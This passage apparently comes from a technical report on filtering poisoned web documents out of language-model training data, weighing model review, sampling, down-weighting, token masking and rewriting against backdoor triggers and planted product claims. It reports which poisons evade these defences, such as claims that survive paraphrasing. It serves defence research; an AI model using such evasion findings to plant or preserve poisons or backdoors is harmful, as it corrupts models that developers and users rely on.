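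The main problem is accuracy. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave six language models and three human annotators the same instructions for finding faults in 322 documents from Poison Fountain. A document counted as faulty if it contained a factual error, a nonexistent software function, a misuse of a real one or broken logic. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators had a kappa of 0.92 among themselves, while the models' kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

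Some models flagged about as many documents as the annotators did, but often disagreed with them about which ones were faulty. GPT-5.4-mini called 64.6% of the documents faulty, close to the annotators' 68.0%, yet its kappa was only 0.48. The models did worst on faults that require reading the whole document, such as broken logic.

We can calculate each model's error rates from the study's figures for its accuracy and the share of documents it called faulty. The best model, Kimi-K2, caught about 79% of the faulty documents and wrongly called about 18% of the others faulty. If it reviewed the running example's 10 million flagged documents with those error rates, it would reject about 780 poisoned documents and 1.8 million legitimate ones. Precision would rise only from 0.0099% to 0.04%. To reach 50%, the reviewer could wrongly reject no more than about one legitimate document in 10,000.

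Better results are likely in practice. None of the six models is among the strongest available today, and nobody tuned the instructions. All 322 documents came from a poisoning service, so even those without a visible fault were probably harder to judge than ordinary web pages. But a developer has to measure a stronger model's errors on the documents the detector flags, since those are the ones the model will review.

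### When a poison looks ordinary

Reviewers will miss poisoned documents if they don't recognise the faults. The annotators in *Anti-AI in the Wild* knew which faults to look for but found none in 103 of the 322 Poison Fountain documents, so reviewers using the same criteria would clear almost a third of the service's output. They would also flag many legitimate documents, because ordinary web pages contain false facts and broken code too.

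Looking things up may not help when the reference is incomplete. The study tested a program that checked names in code against a table built from half of a large code collection. The program flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half as invented because they weren't in the table.

Some poisoned documents contain nothing a reader could check. One of the planted texts that Graf and colleagues tested praised one car maker over another, as many sincere comments do. The evidence that somebody planted it lies in other documents that make the same claim. Reviewers therefore need to see where a document came from and which others resemble it.

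### Who can judge a rare language

Review also requires someone who can read the document. Tonneau and colleagues used native speakers for eight major languages, and the workload was uneven even among these. In their simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to German hate speech, while Arabic required at least ten times as many for a similar result. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated.

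Small languages have few documents, but reviewers who can read them are hard to find. In FineWeb2's 1,394 smallest combinations of language and script, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag at most about 14,000 documents, which would take 233 hours to read, but the developer would need readers for all of those languages.

If nobody can read a language, holding a document out until someone clears it is the same as deleting it. The language then loses every legitimate document that the detector flags, while reviewers restore those in larger languages. A separate threshold for that language makes the flags few enough for one speaker to review. In the earlier example of a language with 20,000 documents, it cuts the reading from 100 hours to a little over three.

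### Read a random sample from each group

Reviewing a random sample of flagged documents won't catch many poisons, but it can show which legitimate documents the filter removes and how valuable they are. The developer can then change a threshold or exempt a group, so a few hours of reading may save thousands of legitimate documents.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* used a standard formula to choose its sample size. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the sample has to contain:

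n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 384 documents

The 0.25 comes from the worst case, a share of 50%. For a small collection, a correction lowers the required sample size, which is why the study needed only 322 of its 1,971 documents. For large collections, the required sample size hardly depends on the size of the collection, so a sample of about 385 is enough for 10 million flags.

But one sample of 385 from all the flags would probably contain none of the 6,000 from the small language, which make up only 0.06% of the total. The developer should therefore take a separate sample from each group. For 50 groups, that means reviewing about 19,000 documents, which would take about 320 hours.

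Counting flags already gives each group's false-positive rate. Reviewers can check things the counts don't show, such as whether the language label is right, whether the flagged pages share a template, and whether the same information exists elsewhere. They need to read a random sample of the flagged pages, because the highest-scored ones aren't typical of what the filter removes.

Sampling is unlikely to find the poisoned documents that the detector missed. In the running example, there are ten of them among 990 million unflagged documents, so even a random sample of a million would probably contain none.

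### Give flagged documents less weight

Milder treatments can be judged by the same break-even rule as deletion. Let m be the share of a poison's harm that a treatment prevents, and k the share of a legitimate document's value that it destroys. Leaving aside the cost of applying it, the treatment pays when:

PmB > (1 − P)kc

For deletion, m and k are both 1. At low precision, the break-even precision of a milder treatment is about k/m times that of deletion, so it is lower only if the treatment spares legitimate documents more than it spares poisons.

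Giving every flagged document less weight doesn't do that by itself. Suppose the developer keeps a random tenth of the flagged documents. This removes 90% of both the flagged poisons and the flagged legitimate documents, so k/m is still 1. About 109 poisons survive, including the ten that the detector missed, and 9 million legitimate documents are lost. With a stricter threshold, the bell-curve detector could leave the same number of poisons and lose only about 310,000 legitimate documents.

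A developer could also keep all flagged documents but give each one less weight, so that the model learns less from it. Reducing the weight gradually as a document's score rises would make better use of the scores. It is unknown whether 990 poisons at a tenth of the normal weight would act like 99 at the normal weight, and there seems to be no published test of down-weighting against poisons.

Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but they did not test this. In their data, about 23% of pages with comment sections allowed such posts, or roughly 0.8% of all crawled pages. Most of the content on those pages is presumably legitimate, and attackers could move to other pages.

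### Remove only the suspicious passage

If a poison is a short passage in a legitimate page, the developer can remove the passage and keep the rest. Suppose the passage has 50 of the document's 1,000 tokens, and a document's value is proportional to its length. Then k is 0.05. If the passage contains the whole poison, m is 1, and the break-even precision falls from 0.01% to 0.0005%. The running example's 1% detector, which narrowly failed the test for deleting whole documents, would easily pass the test for removing passages.

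Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared this approach with removing whole documents. Their aim was to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They used two methods for unwanted tokens:

- In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them.
- In removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

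In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens damaged medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but damaged biology knowledge less. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering documents left it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

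These experiments did not involve poisons, and the difference between the two methods could matter more for a backdoor. If a developer masks only the trigger, the model still reads it and can learn to produce the unwanted response that follows. Removing the trigger, or masking the response, should keep the model from learning to link the two.

Finding the right tokens is also difficult. Rathi and Radford were filtering medical text, which has a recognisable vocabulary, and they trained their classifier on labels derived from the internal activity of another language model. When they added random errors to the classifier's verdicts, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier in large enough models, but it also removes more useful text.

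Removing tokens instead of whole documents doesn't avoid the base-rate problem either. A token classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would remove 10 billion tokens from the running example, as many as deleting 1% of the documents would. Running it only on documents that a detector has already flagged would limit the loss.

The developer may not need a classifier to handle planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text when extracting a page, then dropping them or filtering them more strictly. This keeps the article but loses legitimate discussions, and it does not remove poisons in the main text.

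### Rewrite flagged documents

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to improve their quality, which can also destroy poisons. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in more than 250 pages that had passed their filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia and checked what was left. The last column applies their results to the running example, assuming that the developer rewrites all flagged documents and that all 1,000 poisons are of one kind. The column includes the ten poisons that the detector missed.

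| What the poison contained | Share that survived rewriting | Number left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | about 22 |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% | about 20 |
| The trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% | about 76 |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% | about 700 |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% | about 660 |

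Rewriting worked well against poisons that depend on exact strings. If a backdoor needs 100 poisons, the counts in the first three rows would all be too low. But a good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, so about two thirds of the planted claims remained. At least one fine-tuning attack published in 2026 has also survived paraphrasing. Graf and colleagues checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it, so the effect on a finished model is uncertain.

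Rewriting costs less than human review but more than having a model read the documents. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, rewriting 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $60,000.

How much rewriting harms a legitimate document depends on what the developer wants from it. An article about oil prices may lose little, but a poem, a program or a conversation in African American English could lose most of what makes it useful if a model turns it into encyclopedia prose. If a detector flags African American English more often than other text, rewriting would keep those documents in the corpus but remove the dialect.
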